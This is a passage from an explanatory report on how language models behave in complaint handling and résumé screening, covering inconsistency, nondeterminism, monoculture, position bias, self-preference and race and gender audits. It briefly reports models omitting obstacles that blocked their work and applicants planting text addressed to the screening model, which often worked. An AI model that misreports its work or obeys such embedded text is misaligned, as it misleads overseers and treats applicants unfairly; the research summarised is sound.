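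Differences between groups were small. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies, while sounding urban, suburban or rural made no detectable difference. On the 1,000 complaints, every gap in the share of versions awarded money was at most 0.5 percentage points. When Priest added the 2,000 complaints from an earlier exploratory stage, the largest gap was 0.84 points.

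Arbitrary differences were easier to find. GPT-4o-mini made different monetary decisions on two versions of the same complaint in 3.8% of pairs, GPT-5-mini in 6.3%, and Jev in 2.6% to 3.3%, depending on the set of rewrites. Group averages can hide these differences, because a style that helps one complaint and hurts another has no net effect on the average.

These percentages look low partly because the systems rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of versions. Together with the 3.8% disagreement rate, this implies about a 22% chance that a complaint that won money in one style would get none in another of the 36 styles. For GPT-5-mini, which awarded money to 11.4% of versions, the chance is about 28%.

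The rewriting models could have caused some of the disagreement by altering facts. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. One flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them, and the other in 11.7%. Excluding the suspect rewrites lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate only to 94% of its previous level. The checkers often disagreed about which rewrites had altered facts, so some altered facts may remain.

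Small gaps between groups would mean little if the systems had ignored the complaints altogether. As a positive control (a test that should produce a large effect), Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit the facts of 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error and a dollar loss, and another recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. Switching between these two versions changed the outcome 49 to 387 times as much as the largest style gap in the same system. All three systems were responding to the substance of the complaints, but they were still arbitrary in some cases.

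Priest then tried to remove the style gaps by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%, and the model remained almost as sensitive to the facts. Its individual decisions did not become detectably steadier. Priest attributes this to the standardised text being one more paraphrase, so the decision still depends on its exact wording. The same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps, so that younger and less-educated styles did slightly better. Taking a majority vote across three standard styles tripled the cost and lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change within the margin of error.

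The study doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows which remedy each complaint deserved. A single accuracy figure could also be misleading. Companies paid money in 2.6% of cases in the historical data that Priest used for the prompt, so a program that never paid anyone would match 97.4% of the companies' decisions about money.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are small, older models, and the study used one prompt and artificial writing styles. Its rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. But newer models are not necessarily more consistent. GPT-5-mini gave inconsistent answers more often than GPT-4o-mini, although the comparison is inexact because each model judged its own set of rewrites. Organizations also don't always use the newest model, as the VA review showed.

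### Why the same file can get a different answer

A chatbot can make different decisions even when the wording is identical. Priest gave GPT-4o-mini the same texts again with the temperature set to zero, a setting many developers use to get repeatable answers. The model chose the same remedy in 97.2% of cases. At that rate, rerunning 50,000 files would change about 1,400 outcomes.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. Above zero, it picks at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be picked. At zero, it picks the most probable token, so the same input should in theory always produce the same output (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

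The supplier's computers process requests from many customers together in batches. Batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and because the chips round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) draws on work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that identifies this as a frequent cause of varying answers. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

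These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that their effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A rounding difference won't stop a model that is almost certain to write "approve", but it might change the verdict if "approve" and "refuse" are nearly tied. A model that writes out its reasoning first makes many more of these close choices, and one different word early on can change the rest of the reasoning and the verdict.

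Engineers can remove this source of variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B, a small model, with about 61.5% lower throughput (the amount of work a system completes in a given time). Another project makes only selected requests repeatable, which reduces throughput less when few requests need it. A lender could reasonably accept slower processing for credit decisions and do without repeatability for marketing copy. Repeatability would help the lender reproduce a disputed decision, but a differently worded application could still get a different answer.

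Suppliers also change the models themselves. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a supplier may put a new version behind an existing model name without announcing it. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice changes. Announced releases are frequent too. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), an article by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. A deployer that switches models has to measure its error rate again.

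When a supplier retires a model, the deployer can no longer rerun the decisions it made with that model. If an applicant appeals six months later, the deployer can run the application through the replacement model, but the result won't show whether the original decision was a fluke. A deployer can reduce this risk by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy. It also has to store the prompt, the file, the settings and the answer. The section "How to audit a model in its decision process" explains how to use repeated runs as a test.

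### When the model should not answer

Priest's prompt let the model mark a complaint as needing more information but still made it choose one of the three remedies, a flaw that is easy to build into a decision interface. A program that read only the remedy would have treated a guess like any other decision. Fox's yes-or-no question about the humanities grants didn't even let the model indicate that it needed more information.

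Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports results from AA-Omniscience, a broad test of factual knowledge. At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

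The 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answers 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400 and declines to answer 164. The test also measures what models remember without documents, so it can't predict how often a model will invent an income when it has the payslip. It is more relevant when the payslip is missing and the model has to report that it is missing.

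A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing less. Carbon had the best overall score on AA-Omniscience when Artificial Analysis tested it in October. The rate can also rise or fall when a supplier updates a model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had reduced it from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, but two months later it rose to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. A deployer that relied on the September figure in November would have underestimated the newer model's guessing rate.

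Models that work through several steps on their own can also fail to report that something was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. In lending and hiring, ordinary software can check an application for missing documents before the model processes it.

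### When many firms use the same model

Making a model's decisions more consistent could make its mistakes harder for job applicants to escape. If many employers use the same consistent model with similar prompts, it can wrongly reject the same person at all of them. An erratic model at least gives that person some chance of a different result elsewhere.

The best evidence from real hiring concerns an older technology than chatbots. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a supplier whose models scored applicants on how they played online games. Pymetrics trained its models for individual clients, but many positions shared a model, and 42 models served more than one company. On average, the models recommended rejecting about 42% of applications.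 If four such decisions were independent, roughly 3% of applicants would fail all four, but 10% of the people who applied to four positions did. Among those who applied to ten, 4% failed every time. The paper's own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also shows more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

Bommasani and colleagues made the same calculation for an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company matched the number expected by chance. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the kinds of job, but the contrast suggests that the shared supplier mattered. Still, in a simulation with 939 of the real applicants, each would have passed at least 52 of the 495 pymetrics models. Applicants would have had to apply to about 25 positions to bring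 their risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The evidence for language models comes from experiments. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all firms use the same model, they interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% get no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with only about 0.3% if 20 firms made independent random choices.

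Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case firms that agree about them are not making a mistake. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, examined where the agreement comes from. They asked ten fairly small models with downloadable weights to choose between pairs of candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model had chosen by independent coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

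Most of the increase seems to reflect better judgement, because the candidates' skills, job titles and degrees explained more of the models' choices after post-training. But the models also came to share a bias against older candidates. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. Bone and colleagues used short artificial profiles instead of full résumés, so these percentages are not estimates for the real job market. They swapped the order of the candidates to cancel out any preference for the first or second position (see "How models judge job applications").

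Shared models can also benefit some applicants, though not the good candidates they misjudge. People who appeal to one employer will appeal to the others, so they get more offers and can choose the job they like best. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, Kim and colleagues found that the applicants who got jobs were happiest with them when every firm used the same model. Sending out many applications also became less of an advantage, which helps people who don't have time to do so. The firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the best candidates.

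Nobody knows how common this kind of exclusion is now that employers use chatbots, because they rarely disclose which model they use. An employer can't find out by testing its own system, since the results don't show whom other employers rejected. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standardised audits that compare decisions across firms.

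## How models judge job applications

An employer can check whether its own system picks the better candidate, even though it can't see whom other firms reject. One common test compares a model's choices with recruiters' ratings or past hires, but recruiters make mistakes too. Castleman and colleagues avoid this problem by writing pairs of résumés for which they already know the right answer.

### Two rules for comparing candidates

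The study starts from two axioms. Let R(a) be the set of candidate a's qualifications that are relevant to the job.

- If R(a) contains everything in R(b) and at least one thing more, the screener should prefer a.
- If R(a) and R(b) are identical, the screener should treat a and b as equal, however much they differ in other ways.

Suppose a job calls for SQL, a database language, and preferably Docker, a tool for packaging software. A candidate who knows both should beat one who knows only SQL. Two candidates who know SQL but not Docker should tie, even if one also plays chess. The axioms don't cover the case where one candidate knows only SQL and the other knows only Docker, and such trade-offs are probably common among real applicants.

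Each axiom leads to a measure. Criterion validity measures how much verdicts respond to facts that should matter, and discriminant validity measures how much they ignore facts that should not matter.

Criterion validity = (unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate) ÷ (all unequal pairs)

Discriminant validity = (equal pairs in which the model picks neither candidate) ÷ (all equal pairs)

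An employer needs both figures. A model that never chose anyone would have a discriminant validity of 100% and a criterion validity of zero.

To build the pairs, Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse, a recruiting platform, and had language models extract the required and preferred qualifications. For each job, a model wrote a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications. Removing one to three of these produced a weaker candidate, and adding one to three preferred qualifications produced a stronger one. For the equal pairs, the model reworded the base résumé without changing the qualifications, and the researchers then gave the two versions names or awards that suggested different races or genders. They randomised the order within each pair. Because a model may favour its own writing, they used both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to write the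 résumés.

### Results by model

The nine models in the study could choose either candidate or decline to choose. Ranges in the table show how the results varied depending on which model wrote the résumés. The figures for equal pairs come from software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
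|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Most of the models did well when candidates differed widely, but had more trouble when they differed by only one qualification. Castleman and colleagues suspect that such small differences are common in competitive hiring. Larger and newer models generally did better. All nine are now more than a year old, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

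When a model failed to pick the better candidate, it had usually declined to choose, which accounted for 93% of errors in the median model. In software engineering, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B picked the better candidate about equally often, in 74% and 72% of pairs. But Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose in most of the remaining pairs, so it picked the weaker candidate in only 2% of all pairs, compared with about 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. If a recruiter reviews the undecided pairs, Llama 3.3 70B creates more work but rejects fewer good candidates by mistake. It loses that advantage if the software requires a choice, as many hiring systems do.

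Choosing between equally qualified candidates is a different kind of error, because neither choice can be right. Llama 3.1 8B chose a candidate in 82% of equal pairs. Some models' explanations described the candidates as equally qualified and then cited "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. How often models declined to choose also varied by occupation. GPT-5 declined in 98% of equal pairs for software engineers but 84% for nurse practitioners, while GPT-4o-mini declined in 72% and 46%, respectively. The section "Race and gender in résumé screening" covers which groups benefit when a model does choose.

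The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When a person rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity for software engineering fell from 96% to 69%, while its discriminant validity rose from 37% to 89%, because the new wording made the model call ties much more often. The changes were smaller for most models.

Some of the recorded errors are debatable. In one pair, one résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models declined to choose. The study counts this as a mistake, but the job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a recruiter could reasonably have considered both candidates qualified. In another pair, six of nine models gave no weight to the stronger candidate's only advantage, a sentence claiming curiosity and a passion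 for new technology, which any applicant could write.

Castleman and colleagues also took real, anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum and added or removed qualifications in the same way. Criterion validity for software engineers was 9 percentage points lower on average than with synthetic résumés, mostly because the models declined to choose more often. An employer that tests a system only on synthetic résumés will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works.

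### Scores, verdicts and checklists

A model's judgement of a résumé can depend on the form of answer the employer asks for. Roy and colleagues tested six such forms, or decision interfaces, on four models with downloadable weights, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to surgery. They adapted Castleman's method of adding and removing qualifications. Each job had a base résumé with all the required qualifications, seven versions with one to three of those removed, and seven with one to three preferred qualifications added.

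They also asked experts in these fields to compare a sample of the pairs. The experts agreed with the intended order in 80% of 186 judgements. That supports the design overall, but in the other 20%, an expert did not see the difference they expected a model to detect.

The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model's average judgement became less favourable after required qualifications were removed from the résumé.

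| Model | Yes or no, one removed | Score of 0–100, one removed | Yes or no, three removed | Score of 0–100, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

Scores reflected more of the changes than yes-or-no verdicts did, because a score can fall by a few points, while a verdict changes only if the candidate drops below the model's implicit standard. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of scores, because a score that varied at random would fall in about half the jobs. A result of 7 out of 14 would therefore be no evidence that a model had responded to the change. Most of the results for scores are well above 7 out of 14.

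Adding preferred qualifications rarely changed the yes-or-no verdicts. This is less of a problem because the base résumé already met every requirement, so the right answer was "yes" either way.

A model can give résumés different scores but the same verdict. Roy and colleagues tested MiniMax-M3 on a mid-level backend engineer job that required experience with REST APIs (a type of software interface), SQL databases and automated testing. The model gave the base résumé an average score of 72.0 over 20 runs. The average fell to 59.5 when they removed the evidence for all three skills, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred skills to the base résumé. Yet when asked for a yes or no, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version every time. An employer that saw only the verdicts would not have known that one candidate showed none of the required skills.

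Switching to scores doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which scores are high enough. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced the model's yes-or-no verdicts. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. With a cutoff of 53, MiniMax-M3 would still shortlist the engineer whose average score was 59.5. If the employer used DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cutoff of 73 instead, it would reject even the engineer who met every requirement, because her average score was 72.0.

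The cutoffs differ because nothing in the prompt fixes what a score of 60 means, so each model uses the scale in its own way. Some models also don't apply a consistent standard across the two interfaces. Even the best cutoff reproduced the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B with a balanced accuracy of only about 80%, compared with 99% for Nemotron-3-Ultra. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "yes" verdicts and the share of "no" verdicts that the cutoff reproduces.)

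A close match shows only that a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Roy and colleagues describe the scores as poorly calibrated, but calibration usually means that scores match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Testing that would require data on how well people with different scores did the job. Roy and colleagues recommend that employers run small pilot studies for each kind of job before choosing a cutoff.

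The scores also don't show how a model weighs each skill. The employer had listed SQL and automated testing as required skills. Roy and colleagues estimated that removing the evidence of SQL experience lowered the backend engineer's score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B but only 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing the evidence of automated testing raised the engineer's score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about 2 points.

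A checklist that records whether the résumé shows each qualification makes the model's judgements visible. All four models reliably detected added qualifications but were worse at detecting missing ones. When three required qualifications were removed, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A checklist still helps because a recruiter can compare an entry, such as the one for SQL, with the résumé and correct it. If SQL is mandatory and the corrected checklist shows it is missing, ordinary code can reject the application or refer it to someone with the authority to make an exception.

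General-purpose models may also rarely reject applicants. In a very small study, *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) had nine models act as hiring managers and assess candidates' answers to a personality questionnaire. No model rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave every candidate the top rating. This is weak evidence because the study used a single questionnaire and did not repeat the runs. An employer can easily check for the same pattern by including some clearly unsuitable applications in a test.

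### When the order of the résumés decides

Comparing candidates directly avoids the need for a cutoff, but the order in which a model sees the résumés can affect its choice. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of résumés in both orders, and all four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time.

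The same thing happened with lists of four résumés, which the study presented in all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate was most likely to be chosen when listed last, and less likely the closer it was to the top. A recruiter who pastes applications in the order they arrived could therefore put early applicants at a disadvantage without knowing it.

Other research finds the opposite preference. According to *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a model is much less likely to select a suitable candidate who appears at the end of the prompt than the same candidate near the start. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models on general tasks, not hiring, and found that most models concentrated their choices near the front of the list when given 160 options. The direction of the preference may depend on the model, the prompt or the length of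 the list, so an employer can't correct for the preference without testing its own system.

The simplest safeguard is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same candidate wins twice. For 100 applicants, comparing every pair this way takes 9,900 comparisons. A sorting program needs far fewer comparisons, but it works only if the model's preferences are consistent. If a model prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Carla and Carla to Ana, no ranking fits all three choices. Another option is to rank the whole group several times in different random orders and combine the results, which *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation* describes as an effective way to reduce the bias. Scoring each résumé separately avoids comparisons but brings back the problem of choosing a cutoff, unless the employer interviews the highest scorers.

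### Comparison with a product built for hiring

The evidence so far comes mainly from constructed résumés, but *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) uses about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. It compares general-purpose models with a product made by Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software. All four authors work for Eightfold, which benefits if employers conclude that they need a specialised product.

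The product, Match Score, is a model that Eightfold trained on hiring data. The general-purpose models received only a prompt, the job description and the same résumé, from which Eightfold's software had removed names and other personal details. For each pair of résumé and job, Eightfold knew whether the candidate had succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview, an offer or the job.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Match Score's AUC was 0.85. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 v2 were the best at 0.77, and Llama 3.1-405B was the worst at 0.74.

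This is a substantial difference in ranking, but it almost disappeared when Anzenberg and colleagues used each model's median score as the cutoff and selected candidates at or above it. They measured the result with F1, which combines the share of selected candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates who were selected. Match Score had an F1 of 0.753 and GPT-4.1 had 0.749. A specialised product's advantage may therefore depend on where the employer sets the cutoff.

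The outcomes also favour Match Score because they record whom employers chose, not who would have done the job well. A model trained on earlier hiring data can learn employers' habits, including bad ones, and score well by predicting them. If employers had seen Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview, the ratings would also have influenced the outcomes they were meant to predict. A fairer test would use later job performance.

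Still, the result is plausible because Eightfold trained its model for this task, using data that predated the test data, while the general-purpose models had no examples to learn from. The paper tested models from 2025 and earlier, so it can't show how current ones compare. It also reports larger racial differences for the general-purpose models, which the next section covers.

### The same qualifications in a different format

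Eightfold's software converted every résumé to a standard format before scoring. A recruiter who uses a chatbot may skip this step, and the layout can then affect the result. Chen and Xiao (2026) measured this effect in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five forms: plain bullet points, a wordier version, continuous prose, text polished in the style of AI, and text disordered as if software had extracted it from a file. An automatic check removed versions that had lost or gained qualifications.

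Six small models with downloadable weights scored each résumé separately, and the one with the higher score won each pair. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs. But its decision changed in 30% of cases when both résumés were switched from bullet points to the same alternative format. The other models' decisions changed in 29% to 46% of cases. The problem could be worse with real applicants, who don't all use the same format.

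Some of these changes are harmless. A new decision can correct an earlier mistake, and some pairs were equally qualified, so a tie could become a narrow win. Two keyword-based programs changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions, but they ranked the stronger candidate higher less than half the time. Most of the keywords also stayed the same in the test, which made these programs less likely to change their decisions.

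### Applications written by models

Many applicants now use a chatbot to write or polish their applications. Several studies find that models favour such text, especially their own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before chatbots became common. They had nine models write a new version of each résumé's opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

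After statistical adjustment for writing quality, five larger models favored their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's 82-point gap means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Better writing explains some of the raw preference, but probably not all of it. In a smaller check, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own summaries when human judges had preferred the human-written ones.

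The models did not always prefer their own summaries to those of other models. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. This suggests that part of the effect comes from a shared preference for a certain style, not from recognition of the model's own work.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each simulation, the model chose four applications from a pool of ten. The pool contained two versions of each of five candidates' applications, one with the human-written summary and one with a summary written by the evaluating model. On average, the versions with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gaps were largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

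Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the preference for AI text from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Taking a majority vote among GPT-4o and two very small models reduced the preference to 30. Before using this method, an employer would need to check that the small models can recognise a good candidate. If they choose almost at random, adding them would weaken the larger model's useful judgements as well as its preference for AI text.

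The effect may be much smaller when a model is given the candidate's work history. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, based on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both.

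When the evaluating models saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above the average letter for the same candidate, and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 0.53 below. When the evaluators also had the CV, the largest average gain for any writer fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, strong candidates scored about 2.25 points higher than moderately suitable ones when the models judged the CV alone. The evaluators' preference for their own letters reached 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash with the CV included, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none.

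Even small differences can matter near a cutoff. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used an unfavoured model and moderately suitable ones used a favoured model, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place because of the choice of model. The two models that applicants could run free on their own laptops did worst, which may disadvantage people who don't pay for a better one. Pagan and colleagues traced most of the preferences to measurable features of the writing, such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement.

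This study had no letters written by people, so it can't show how much of the disadvantage Xu and colleagues found would remain with a full CV. It does suggest that employers should avoid scoring cover letters or summaries in isolation. Polished letters may also be less useful to employers than they used to be. In an analysis of the job platform Freelancer.com cited by Pagan and colleagues, Galdin and Silbert found that widespread AI use made written applications less informative and led to highly able workers being hired 19% less often.

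Applicants can also try to influence the model's judgment by including text addressed to it in their applications. Roy and colleagues found that this often worked, and that clearly separating the application from the employer's instructions reduced the risk, though more for some models than others.

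## Race and gender in résumé screening

If a résumé's layout can sway a model, the applicant's name might too. A correspondence audit tests this by submitting matched applications that differ in only one signal, usually a name that suggests a particular race or gender. If the two applications get different results, the difference must come from that signal or from chance.

### From job advertisements to language models

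Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés with distinctively White or Black names to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names, and that the rate for White names was about 3.2 percentage points, or 50%, higher.

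Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later ran the much larger experiment that Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed. They found a 1.6-point gap in favour of White names within the same employer and type of job. Bone and colleagues note that the gap varied widely between employers.

Auditing a model is much faster than running a field experiment, because a researcher can submit one résumé under dozens of names in a few minutes. But a field experiment tests the employer's real hiring process, while a model's auditor usually has to invent one, including the prompt, the job and the answer format.

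### Findings from 2024

Several early audits found the same kind of discrimination in models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find the résumés closest to a job description. These models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study, cites an earlier audit in which Black women's names drew the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates. In another audit it cites, hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on the prompt.

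Evidence on gender from earlier models was mixed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that JobFair, a 2024 test of ten models, found seven biased against men in at least one industry. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from the same period on 120 real résumés. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with an identical résumé, but most recommended lower pay for women. Newer models have replaced nearly all of these, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

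### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues followed Kline's design as closely as they could. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They gave each candidate separately to fourteen models, which answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. They also tested thirteen of the models on 48,048 pairs that differed in gender.

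A pair reveals a preference only if the two candidates get different answers. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate passes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does.

Race gap = (b − c) ÷ (all pairs)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the difference is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. Its statistic, (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c), would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time if the model had no preference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, where b is 953 and c is 443, the statistic is 186.

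The table shows half of the models. "None" means that the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Only White name passed | Only Black name passed | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.1 for White names | 1.9 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | None | 5.8 for women |
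| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 for Black names | 0.8 for women |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | None | 0.7 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | 1.0 for Black names | 2.1 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | None | None |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.6 for Black names | 0.7 for women |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White or male candidates. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women.

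Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first overcorrected the bias that models had learned from their training text, then moved closer to neutral. That fits the results for OpenAI's models, which favoured White names in 2023, Black names in 2024 and neither in 2026. But they didn't test this explanation, and the reversal depends on a single older model. JobFair found that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested, the opposite of Gao's result, so the age of the model can't be the whole explanation.

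The size of a gap can also mislead. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected so few candidates that a gap of 2.1 percentage points meant it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones. GPT-oss-120b had no significant race gap, but it still gave the two candidates different answers in 12% of pairs. These differences favored each group almost equally often, so they were arbitrary rather than a disparity between groups, and some would probably have occurred even if the names had been the same.

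### Five models and 36 comparisons

The findings may conflict because studies put the question to the models in different ways. In a study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care most urgently).

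They sent a total of 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They used 12 profiles in each field and gave every profile 40 names, five for each gender in each of four racial groups. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons before collecting the data. In each field and for each type of question, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. Even if the models had no bias, 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms, so they applied a statistical correction. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction.

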